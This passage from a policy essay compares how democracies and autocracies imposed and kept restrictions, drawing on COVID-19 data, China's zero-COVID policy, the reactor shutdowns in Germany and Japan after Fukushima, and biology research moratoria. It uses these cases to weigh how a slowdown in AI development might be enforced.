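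Other researchers disagree. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a 2023 review, lists a study of 152 countries in which democracy did not predict how fast governments tightened their rules. Political scientists who timed each kind of restriction separately in 186 countries, up to June 2021, also found that authoritarian governments were no quicker. Authoritarian governments may therefore have moved faster in the first months, but that finding depends on which measures researchers count and how they classify regimes. A 2024 review, *Government Type and Police Role in COVID-19 Control*, concluded that authoritarian countries made decisions faster and that democracies generally made better ones, but it warned of possible ideological bias in the studies it covered.

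A rule also has to change what people do. *Disease and democracy* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2023) compared lockdown rules with daily data on people's movements in more than 130 countries. The first version of the study, from 2020, covered 111 countries between February and April of that year. It took the strictness of the rules from an Oxford University database and movement data from Google, which tracks the phones of users who allow it to. For a given number of infections, autocracies had rules about 17 percent stricter, but at equal strictness, movement fell about 20 percent more in democracies.

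The two differences roughly cancel out. In a democracy, making the rules 10 percent stricter was associated with a fall in movement of about 5 percent, compared with about 4 percent in an autocracy. If the autocracy made its rules 11.7 percent stricter instead, movement would fall by about 4.7 percent, which is close to the democracy's result but takes stricter orders to reach.

The gap remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for income, geography and experience with earlier epidemics. They also adjusted for a state's ability to enforce its rules, but measured it by the share of the workforce in the armed forces, a crude proxy for competent administration. The Oxford index records what governments ordered, so an autocracy that announced a curfew but did not enforce it would appear to have strict rules and low compliance. Google's users in poor countries are also richer than average, and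 Google published no mobility data for China, where its services are mostly blocked. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers wrote that the correlations do not establish cause.

### Counting the dead

Official statistics made autocracies look much better at saving lives. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compared 91 relatively democratic countries with 81 relatively autocratic ones. By late September 2021, the democracies had reported an average of 116 Covid deaths per 100,000 people, and the autocracies had reported 39.

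Researchers check those numbers against excess deaths, meaning all deaths in a period minus the number expected without the pandemic. This measure includes Covid deaths that nobody tested for or admitted to, as well as deaths that occurred because hospitals were full, and it falls when lockdowns prevent traffic accidents and flu. Knutsen and Kolvani used The Economist's estimates, which implied that the democracies had missed an average of 51 deaths per 100,000 people and the autocracies 152. Adding these to the official figures gives about 167 deaths per 100,000 in the democracies and 191 in the autocracies, so the autocracies' apparent advantage disappears.

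Some of the undercounting was innocent. Peru had few tests but at first counted only people who had tested positive, and its official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764 when it changed the definition. Belarus's undercounting is harder to excuse, because the government stopped publishing general mortality figures in 2020 and never reported more than 11 Covid deaths in a day before August 18, 2021. Passport records that hackers obtained suggested that excess deaths were about 14 times the official Covid toll.

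Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, reached a similar result using WHO figures for March 2020 to December 2021. In the 93 countries that published total deaths, the most autocratic missed about 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic, after adjusting for infections, age, vaccination, income and the quality of government. Democracies also had somewhat fewer excess deaths, but that result was weak and lost statistical significance when Neumayer and Plümper added 65 countries whose deaths the WHO had to estimate. These estimates partly rely on official Covid deaths, so a government that lied about those would also look better in the larger sample.

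The advantage of democracies looks larger in a smaller sample. Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 80 countries in 2020, before vaccines were widely available. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people; the average was 923 per million. But only ten of the countries were authoritarian, because many others did not publish usable figures. The index also includes how well a government functions, so competence rather than democracy may explain part of the result.

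The Economist's estimates have a similar weakness. Where a country published no reliable figures, a model estimated its excess deaths from 121 indicators, a few of which measured how democratic the country was. The model could therefore have assigned more deaths to autocracies partly because they were autocracies. Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge this, and after adjusting for other factors they found no clear overall link between democracy and excess deaths. The undercounting is much better established than any difference in how many people died.

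### Coalitions, capacity and trust

Selectorate theory is one explanation for why regimes might behave differently. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every leader needs a winning coalition, the people whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. In a democracy this may be millions of voters, and in an autocracy a few thousand generals, officials and businesspeople. The leader picks this coalition from the selectorate, the larger group of everyone who has some say in choosing a leader.

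Suppose a leader has a budget of R and a coalition of W people. The leader can give each of them a private reward worth R/W, or spend the money on a public good, such as disease control, that is worth B to each person in the country. The coalition will prefer the public good if B is greater than R/W. With a billion dollars and a coalition of 1,000, the private reward is a million dollars each, and few public goods are worth that much to each person. With a coalition of 10 million, the reward is only $100. So a democratic leader can be as selfish as a dictator and still have more reason to protect the public.

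Protection from dangerous AI is also a public good, so on this theory an autocrat would tend to provide too little of it unless the danger threatened the coalition itself. Tegmark had such a danger in mind when he argued that the Chinese leadership would not want to build something it could not control. An AI that helped criminals write malware would threaten the public more than the coalition, and might not prompt the same caution.

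The second explanation is state capacity, which is close to what Mann called infrastructural power. Knutsen and Kolvani let the estimated effect of democracy on deaths vary linearly with capacity, which they measured by whether officials follow the law and treat people impartially. They found that democracies had somewhat more deaths than autocracies where officials were least reliable. The difference became too small to detect at about the level of Egypt or Bosnia and Herzegovina. Democracies had significantly fewer deaths from about the level of Mexico or Poland upward.

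State capacity mattered a good deal in its own right. Moving from the least to the most impartial administration was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people, but Knutsen and Kolvani could not detect this benefit in the most autocratic countries. An efficient bureaucracy may not help much if leaders do not want it to save lives or to tell them the truth. Early in the pandemic, Bosancianu, Dionne and colleagues (2020), in *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, also found that capacity explained deaths better than accountability to citizens did, but they warned that this could change.

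The third explanation is public trust. *Government Reactions, Citizens' Responses, and COVID-19 around the World* (2022) treats the pandemic as a collective action problem. Everyone gains if the virus stops spreading, but each person would rather let others make the sacrifices. People are more willing to cooperate if they trust the government's advice and expect their neighbors to follow it. This could explain why democracies got more obedience from milder rules. Martín-Martín and colleagues found that political culture, which includes public support for democratic institutions, was the part of the democracy index most closely tied to lower deaths.

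An AI slowdown depends less on the general public than a lockdown does, because only a few companies have to comply. But each company, like the carmakers in their price war, would want to know that the others had stopped too. A strict order would not give them that assurance if they did not believe the government was checking.

These explanations are hard to test separately because the same countries tend to be democratic, rich and well run. Rich countries have better hospitals and more people who can work from home, but also older populations, who are more likely to die of Covid. Statistical adjustment only partly solves this. If democracy makes governments more effective, comparing countries with equally effective governments leaves part of democracy's benefit out of the estimate. But if wealth makes it easier for countries to be both democratic and effective, not adjusting for effectiveness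 overstates that benefit.

The averages are also of limited use for judging China. Most autocracies are poorer and less capable than China, and only a few others, such as Vietnam and some Gulf monarchies, combine strong administration with tight political control. Neumayer and Plümper note that China's low death rate in the early years of the pandemic does not show that autocracies do well in general. Likewise, Belarus's poor record does not show what China can enforce.

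### China's zero-COVID policy

From January 23, 2020, to December 6, 2022, the Chinese government tried to stop every COVID-19 outbreak. Local officials tested whole cities, traced and quarantined the contacts of infected people, and locked down affected districts. The policy worked very well at first. After the first outbreak, most Chinese cities returned to nearly normal life, and China's economy grew in 2020 while most others shrank.

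Huang, Li and Yin (2023), in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated from internet searches about mourning and funerals that about 1.48 million fewer people died during the 35 months of zero-COVID than would have died in normal times. That seems high, because the comparison is with years without a pandemic, but there is little doubt that the policy kept deaths low for almost three years. Neither the cryptocurrency ban nor the tutoring restrictions held nearly as well, so zero-COVID is the best evidence that the Chinese state can keep a costly restraint in force.

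In 2022 the Omicron variant spread so fast that the policy became much harder to sustain. Shanghai had been proud of containing outbreaks without closing the whole city. In March, police investigated two people for spreading rumors that a lockdown was coming. The city began one on March 28, planning to close each half for about four days, but most of its 25 million people were confined for around two months. Many ran short of food, and officials separated some infected children from their parents until a public outcry made them relent. The city officially recorded fewer than 600 deaths.

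The leadership responded by making the policy harder to question. In May the Party's top leaders promised to fight any words or actions that distorted or doubted it. A few days later the head of the WHO said the policy was not sustainable, and censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. That October, Xi defended zero-COVID at the Party congress that gave him a third term as leader.

China did not use the time it gained very well. It had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but its vaccines were less effective against Omicron, and the government never authorized foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens on the mainland. In November 2022, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. Local governments had spent heavily on mass testing, and a vaccination drive among the elderly would have made it safer to stop.

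Scientists had warned about this in public. In May 2022, Cai and colleagues published a model in *Nature Medicine* that predicted 1.55 million deaths within six months if China let Omicron spread. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cai and colleagues also recommended how the country could reopen safely on a planned schedule. The government had about seven months to act on this advice. The leaders knew of the danger this time, but preparing to lift the zero-COVID policy would have meant admitting that it had to end.

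On November 11, 2022, the Chinese government shortened quarantines and discouraged unnecessary mass testing. Infections kept rising. On November 24, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Over the following days, people protested in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. A few in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

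On December 7 the government abandoned the policy. The protests probably hastened the decision, but officials had already begun to loosen the rules, Omicron was spreading despite the lockdowns, and local governments were running out of money. The change came at the start of winter, with little notice to hospitals. Surveillance by the national CDC suggested that about nine in ten people caught the virus between December 16 and January 19.

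A leadership with few checks could therefore keep a policy in place long after it had begun to cause severe harm, then drop it almost overnight. Ending an AI slowdown that abruptly could also be dangerous. A government that had stopped training runs for three years without using the time to make AI safer might give in to economic pressure and let every developer restart at once, with better chips and methods than before. Critics in a freer country might have ended the slowdown sooner, but they would also have had more opportunity to demand that the government prepare.

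### How many died after the reversal

China reported about 60,000 Covid deaths in health facilities from early December 2022 to January 12, 2023, and about 81,000 hospital deaths by January 30. Outside researchers could not check these counts against national death records, because the government had not released them.

*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used obituaries instead. Two universities in Beijing and one in the northeastern city of Harbin published a notice whenever one of their roughly 47,000 current and retired employees died. In December 2022 the two Beijing universities reported 130 deaths, about five times the expected number.

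To extend this to the rest of China, the researchers counted searches for words such as "crematorium" and "funeral parlor" on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine. These searches closely tracked deaths in Beijing and Heilongjiang. The researchers assumed the same relationship held everywhere, so a province where searches rose half as much as in Beijing would have had half the proportional rise in deaths. They then multiplied that rise by the province's normal number of deaths. They estimated that 3.3 times as many people as usual died in Beijing. About 16,400 people would normally have died there in those two months, so this meant about 37,700 excess deaths.

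The estimated total for mainland China was 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over, with a range from 0.71 million to 4.43 million. The range is wide because the estimate is based on 203 deaths at three universities. It could be too high because retired academics are older than most people, or too low because they get better medical care.

Fung and colleagues reviewed seven studies of deaths after zero-COVID ended. Four gave national estimates, from about 0.71 million to 1.87 million. Huang, Li and Yin's estimate was the lowest, largely because they assumed that more people would have died anyway, about 730,000 a month compared with Xiao and colleagues' 650,000. On their figures, zero-COVID still saved about 767,000 lives on balance.

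Fung and colleagues judged all the national estimates to be at high risk of bias. The two most reliable studies used death records, but only from parts of Shanghai. In one district, 20,990 people died between December 7 and February 23, 174 percent more than the normal number of about 7,650. In a town of 66,703 people, the increase was 154 percent. Xiao and colleagues had used searches and obituaries to estimate a 176 percent increase for Shanghai as a whole, so their method seems to have worked well there at least.

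In 2023 the government of Zhejiang, a province of about 66 million people near Shanghai, published figures showing 171,000 cremations in the first three months of the year, about 73 percent more than a year earlier, and then removed them. The increase implies roughly 72,000 extra deaths. Xiao and colleagues estimated 92,000 for December and January. The two periods overlap only in January, but the numbers are similar enough to make a national total above a million plausible. Even the lowest national estimate in the review is almost nine times the official count of hospital deaths. Deaths at home or from other causes explain part of the gap, but a government that wanted to inform the public could have published the death records.

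### Pollution, growth and climate promises

Autocracies also misreport other statistics in their own favor. In a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the economist Luis Martínez compared governments' reports of economic growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as a country gets richer. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The results suggest that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent, so true growth of 4 percent could be reported as 5.4 percent. Differences in industry or electricity supply did not explain the gap. The exaggeration was also greater where governments had more to gain from it, which makes honest error less likely.

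Democracies may be more honest about their results without always achieving more. A 2009 study by the political scientists Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer examined climate policy in 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. It found that democracies made stronger political commitments, such as joining climate agreements and reporting their emissions, but that democracy's effect on emissions themselves was ambiguous. The data end before China became the world's largest emitter and before most countries had serious climate policies, so the study is better evidence of governments' willingness to make commitments than of what either kind of government can achieve when it tries.

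China's campaign against air pollution is a better test of that. In January 2013 thick smog covered Beijing, where the American embassy had been publishing its own hourly readings for years. That September the central government ordered the Beijing region to cut fine particles, the most harmful common pollutant, by about 25 percent within four years. Officials closed coal boilers, limited the number of cars and moved or shut factories. In the winter of 2017 some northern villages lost their coal stoves before their gas heating worked, and the environment ministry had to let them burn coal again.

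China's campaign against air pollution was clumsy in places, but it worked. Fine-particle pollution across the country fell by about 42 percent between 2013 and 2021, according to the University of Chicago's satellite-based Air Quality Life Index. The United States took decades to make a comparable reduction after its Clean Air Act of 1970. Selectorate theory does not rule out such success, since Party leaders' families also breathe Beijing's air. Pollution also threatened public support for the Party, and residents could see whether the sky was clear.

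Before the campaign, much of the official pollution data was wrong. Local officials ran the monitoring stations and faced pressure to show clean air. Around 2012, the central government began installing automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to the capital. In a 2022 paper, Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared each city's readings just before and just after its monitors became automatic. Reported particulate levels jumped by about 35 percent and stayed higher, though the air had not become dirtier. People also began searching online for masks and air filters more often, which suggests that the earlier figures had misled them about the risk.

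Taking control of the measurements away from local officials therefore removed much of the distortion, but some cheating continued. In Linfen, a coal city in northern China, officials had people interfere with the new monitors about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018, partly by blocking the air intakes and spraying them with water. The environment ministry noticed the odd readings, and a court convicted 16 people.

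Beijing could monitor AI training in a similar way by installing meters in data centers that report electricity and chip use directly to the central government. This would make it harder for a province to protect a local developer. Foreign governments would still have to trust Beijing to pass on the readings, because satellites cannot detect what chips are computing the way they can measure smog.

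## Reactor shutdowns in Japan and Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in northeastern Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany shut its oldest reactors within a week. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and within 14 months none were running. In 2010, Germany had decided to run its plants for longer and Japan had planned to build more. Both governments faced elections, independent courts and powerful electricity companies, yet they stopped a technology they had promoted for decades.

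### Germany's moratorium

Germany had changed its nuclear power policy before Fukushima. A 2002 law gave each plant an allowance of electricity that it could still produce before closing. Companies could transfer allowances to newer plants, so the law set no final closing date. In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition raised the allowances, which extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years.

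Three months later Merkel suspended the extension and announced that eight reactors would close for three months: the seven oldest and one with a history of faults. Three of the eight were already out of service. The state governments, which supervise the plants, carried out the order within days. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) criticizes Merkel for acting without consulting anyone or asking independent regulators whether the plants were safe. World Nuclear News speaks for the industry, but the courts later agreed about the lack of consultation.

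Merkel faced an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed since 1953. On March 27 the state elected a coalition led by the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-reactor protests of the 1970s. On June 30 the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the eight reactors permanently and the other nine by fixed dates, the last at the end of 2022. After Russia cut its gas deliveries, parliament let the final three run until April 15, 2023. The German phase-out survived two changes of coalition and an energy crisis with a delay of three and a half months, whereas Chinese officials relaxed their restrictions on tutoring when the economy slowed.

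### The legal price

The energy company RWE sued over the order of March 18, 2011, that closed its two Biblis reactors in the state of Hesse. A Hessian court ruled in February 2013 that the order was illegal, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. Power Magazine reported that the state's environment ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing and had exceeded its discretion. The Federal Administrative Court then rejected the state's appeal. By then the new law had closed Biblis permanently, so RWE could seek damages but not restart the reactors.

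No other company had challenged the moratorium in time. In April 2011 EnBW publicly doubted that the moratorium was legal but said it would not go to court. It later sought 261 million euros in compensation and lost because it had not immediately used every legal means to avert the damage, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*.

The companies also challenged the 2011 law itself, and in December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it, for reasons summarized in its press release *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). Parliament could cancel the 12-year extension without compensating the companies, because the extension was a recent political decision and the companies had done nothing to earn it. But the state had to make up for two other losses. The first was the part of their 2002 allowances that RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall could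 not use before the new closing dates. Parliament had granted those allowances partly to compensate them for the original phase-out. The second was any money companies had invested in their plants between December 8, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium.

The judges also ruled that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger. They reasoned that when a technology is this risky, lawmakers may give weight to an event that only makes the public more aware of the risk. A German parliament that wanted to slow AI could use the same argument without waiting for proof of a specific new danger.

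In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament still had not repaired the law. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies 2.428 billion euros, or about 29 euros for each person in Germany, according to ANSA's *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear* (2021). Vattenfall was to receive about 1.42 billion and RWE 880 million, according to DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*. The deal did not delay the phase-out. The Chinese tutoring company New Oriental spent a similar sum on closing its classes but had no comparable claim on the state. Such compensation makes a halt more expensive, but it also gives companies a reason to settle.

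### How Japan's reactors stopped

Japan never banned nuclear power. When the earthquake struck, 37 of its 54 reactors were operating, and 11 of those shut down automatically. The others could run only until their next inspection, because Japanese law required every reactor to stop for a routine check every 13 months, according to the Foreign Press Center Japan. Reactors normally restarted soon after these checks, but after the accident the government effectively froze restarts, so one reactor after another stopped for inspection and stayed off. In July 2011, the government required power companies to assess how each reactor would withstand extreme events before turning it back on.

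Prime Minister Naoto Kan intervened directly at only one plant, Hamaoka, on the coast southwest of Tokyo. Government seismologists had estimated an 87 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 in that region within 30 years. In a statement of May 6, 2011, published by the Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, Kan said he had asked the owner, Chubu Electric, to suspend all the reactors there. He had no legal power to order this, but a senior Chubu official said the request carried "the weight close to an order," according to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*. Chubu was a regional monopoly that needed the government's permission to change its prices, so it had good reason to comply. The two reactors still running at Hamaoka stopped on May 13 and 14.

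The last reactor, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido, went offline for an inspection on May 5, 2012. World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage* reported that the inspection would take about 71 days. More than 14 years later, the reactor is still off, and its owner hopes to restart it in 2027.

By May 2012 Kan had left office, and his successor, Yoshihiko Noda, wanted to restart the reactors. *Official wavering made nuclear-free dreams a reality*, an article reposted by the Buddhist network INEB, observed that the shutdown was not the result of a concerted policy. The reactors stayed off because the rules required a decision to restart each one, and nobody with enough authority was willing to make it.

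Prime Minister Noda restarted two reactors at the Ohi plant in July 2012, but they stopped again in September 2013. Meanwhile, a new Nuclear Regulation Authority wrote stricter safety standards, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015. The law did not require the consent of local governments, but power companies were unwilling to restart reactors without it. In 2016 the U.S. Energy Information Administration reported that two of the five reactors the regulator had approved were idle because of legal challenges.

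By August 2026, 15 reactors had returned to commercial operation under the new standards, according to *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) by JAIF, an industry association. Nine had done so by the end of 2018. Of the original 54 reactors, 18 are still waiting to return and companies have permanently closed 21. The latest restart, in January 2026, was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. It belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also ran Fukushima Daiichi.

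Japan's official policy has also reversed. Its February 2025 energy plan dropped a promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as much as possible, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026). One reason is that the government expects AI data centers to need more electricity, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

### What the power companies hid

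TEPCO had concealed problems long before the accident. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected its reactors for General Electric told the Japanese government that TEPCO was hiding cracks. Officials gave TEPCO the engineer's name and took two years to make the matter public. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records since the 1980s. Its president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for inspections.

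In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit Fukushima Daiichi, where the defenses were designed for a maximum of about 6 meters. Executives asked for more research and did not build a higher wall. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant.

A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. Japan's nuclear regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the Soviet regulator had been before Chernobyl.

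Chubu deceived even the new, independent regulator when it wanted to restart two of the Hamaoka reactors and had to show that they could survive a strong earthquake. The company said it had randomly collected 20 sets of seismic data and picked one close to the average, but it had asked a contractor to choose favorable data from a pool of more than 1,000, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). After the regulator began asking questions in May 2025, the company allegedly rewrote material in 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation.

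An outside panel found that Chubu employees had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate earthquake safety data (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). In September 2026, Chubu withdrew its applications to restart the Hamaoka reactors, and its president and chairman resigned (Yamaguchi, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*, 2026).

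In February 2025, a whistleblower reported the fraud to the regulator through a system set up under the law on nuclear reactors. This time officials delayed announcing the case partly to protect the source, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. That was a clear improvement on 2000. But by then Chubu had been seeking permission to restart Hamaoka for 11 years, and the regulator's own engineers had not caught the manipulation. AI companies also run many of the tests that governments rely on, and a regulator that sees only the results they choose to submit could be fooled in the same way.

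### What the shutdowns cost

Neither country's speed proves that its decision was wise. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data to estimate how Germany would have produced its electricity without the 2011 closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly because pollution from fossil fuels killed more people. In their view, policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

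The figure is uncertain, and an earlier version of the paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put it at about $12 billion a year. But even by the lowest estimate, the closures cost more each year than Germany paid the power companies in total. The companies could sue for their losses, while most people who breathed dirtier air never knew that the phase-out had affected them.

In Japan, imported coal, gas and oil replaced the reactors, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 percent in four years. This made electricity more expensive, at different times and by different amounts across the country. Prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region and 15 percent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that households used less electricity as prices rose,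 especially in winter, and that more people died in very cold weather. The study attributes at least 1,280 deaths to higher prices in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. These cities had 28 percent of Japan's population, so the researchers estimate more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

The national figure assumes that people elsewhere reacted as city dwellers did. The shutdown also did not cause the whole price increase, since electricity prices rose by 14 percent in Okinawa, which had never had a reactor. Even so, the estimated death toll from higher prices looks large next to that of the accident. An earlier brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) gives 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If higher prices killed about 1,100 people a year, the shutdown would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima roughly every 15 months to save lives on balance.

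That calculation leaves out the possibility of a much worse accident. In March 2011 a government adviser drew up a scenario in which people as far away as Tokyo might have had to leave. Nobody yet knew whether other plants had the same weaknesses as Fukushima. That uncertainty was a good reason to shut them down for some months and inspect them, but a weaker reason to keep sound reactors off for years. A long AI slowdown could do similar harm, for example by delaying useful medicines, and the people who would have benefited would be just as hard to identify.

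### China's pause in approvals

On March 16, 2011, the same day as the German ministry's notice, China's State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections of existing ones. It resumed approvals in October 2012, under stricter standards and only for coastal sites. China's 13 operating reactors ran throughout the suspension. More than two dozen others were under construction, and work continued on most of them.

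The Chinese leadership had at least as much power to close reactors as Merkel or Kan, and less to lose in the short run, because nuclear plants supplied only about 2 percent of China's electricity. But it did not want to give up nuclear power, which it was counting on for future growth. China's reactors were also newer than Germany's oldest ones, which made closing them harder to justify. China has since become the world's leading builder of reactors and has recently approved about ten a year.

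A pause in approvals is closer to Barnett's plan for AI than the German closures were, because it leaves existing reactors running and holds back new ones. China sustained such a pause for 19 months and kept inland sites off limits for years afterward, but it never had to show that it would give up nuclear power.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Japan and Germany were unusual even among democracies. France, the United States and South Korea kept most of their reactors running after the same accident. Germany already had a phase-out law and a party in parliament that had campaigned against nuclear power for three decades. In Japan, governors and mayors who answered to local voters could hold up a restart. People who worry about AI have no party of comparable strength behind them yet. Local opposition can block a data center, but the developer can often build elsewhere, whereas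 a power company can't move a reactor.

After Fukushima, politicians could also point to a disaster that everyone had seen. AI has had no comparable disaster, and an accident inside a company's computers might be hard to explain to voters or even to prove. Germany's response suggests that a disaster abroad can be enough to prompt restrictions. If an AI system did serious harm in one country, another might restrain its own developers even if it had learned nothing new about their models.

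Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in that both have few sites. Germany had 17 reactors, all licensed, with owners known to the authorities, and anyone watching the grid could tell whether a plant was running. Large AI data centers are about as easy to find, but most governments don't license training runs. Apart from the American order against two AI models in 2026, governments have little experience stopping AI.

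Japan's inspection rule suggests one way to make large AI training runs easier to stop. If developers needed new permission every few months to continue a run, a divided government would halt it by failing to agree, whereas now the same indecision lets training continue. But if no one decided on the halt, it may be unclear how to end it, as the owners of the 18 idle reactors have found.

Frontier AI models would be harder to replace than nuclear power was. Electricity from coal works just as well as electricity from reactors, and Germany could also import power from neighbors that kept their reactors. Most people could get by with existing AI models during a slowdown, but governments and companies want frontier models partly to stay ahead of their rivals, and older models wouldn't help with that. Germany faced no such rivalry over nuclear power, since it lost nothing when France kept its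 reactors running.

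## Halting a field of research in the United States and the Soviet Union

The research behind frontier AI would be harder to stop than a reactor because skilled people can continue it wherever they go. Since the 1970s, American scientists and officials have several times halted biology experiments that looked dangerous. The Soviet Union went much further in 1948 and shut down genetics research, which posed no danger, while its physicists were building an atomic bomb.

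### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the resulting recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and spread. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments.

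Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974, and their letter appeared in *Science* on July 26. In it, they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, signed the letter.

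The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the recombinant DNA moratorium the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. That is hard to prove because nobody inspected laboratories, but it is plausible. Few laboratories had the technique, their scientists knew one another, and anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. There was also little money at stake, since Genentech, the first big company based on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

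In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. A committee of the Academy approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that May.

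The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and sealed cabinets. The NIH could withdraw money from a university that broke the rules, but it had no such power over a company that paid for its own research.

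On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for this work. Two weeks later it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months while a panel of residents studied the question.

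Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the panel recommended letting the research continue under special rules, which the council made law in February 1977. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had wanted a complete ban. The Cambridge City Council ordinance required laboratories to write safety manuals and train their staff. It applied no matter who paid for the research, so the city could regulate work that the NIH could not. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the city's later biotechnology boom. Being next to Harvard and MIT surely mattered more, but the ordinance evidently did not keep companies away.

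In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other teams to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe under federal rules. They destroyed the material, and the public learned of the incident only when *Science* reported it that fall. The NIH began loosening its guidelines in 1978, as experiments failed to reveal the dangers that Berg and his colleagues had feared.

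### Pauses in gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a germ deadlier or better at spreading. In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers then agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

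The American government paused funding for certain types of gain-of-function research on October 17, 2014. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites a series of safety incidents at government laboratories as the reason. That summer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus.

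Under the *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), agencies would release no new money for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. According to a Q&A from the Department of Health and Human Services, officials stopped existing work under government contracts but asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily, so the government relied partly on consent even from researchers it funded.

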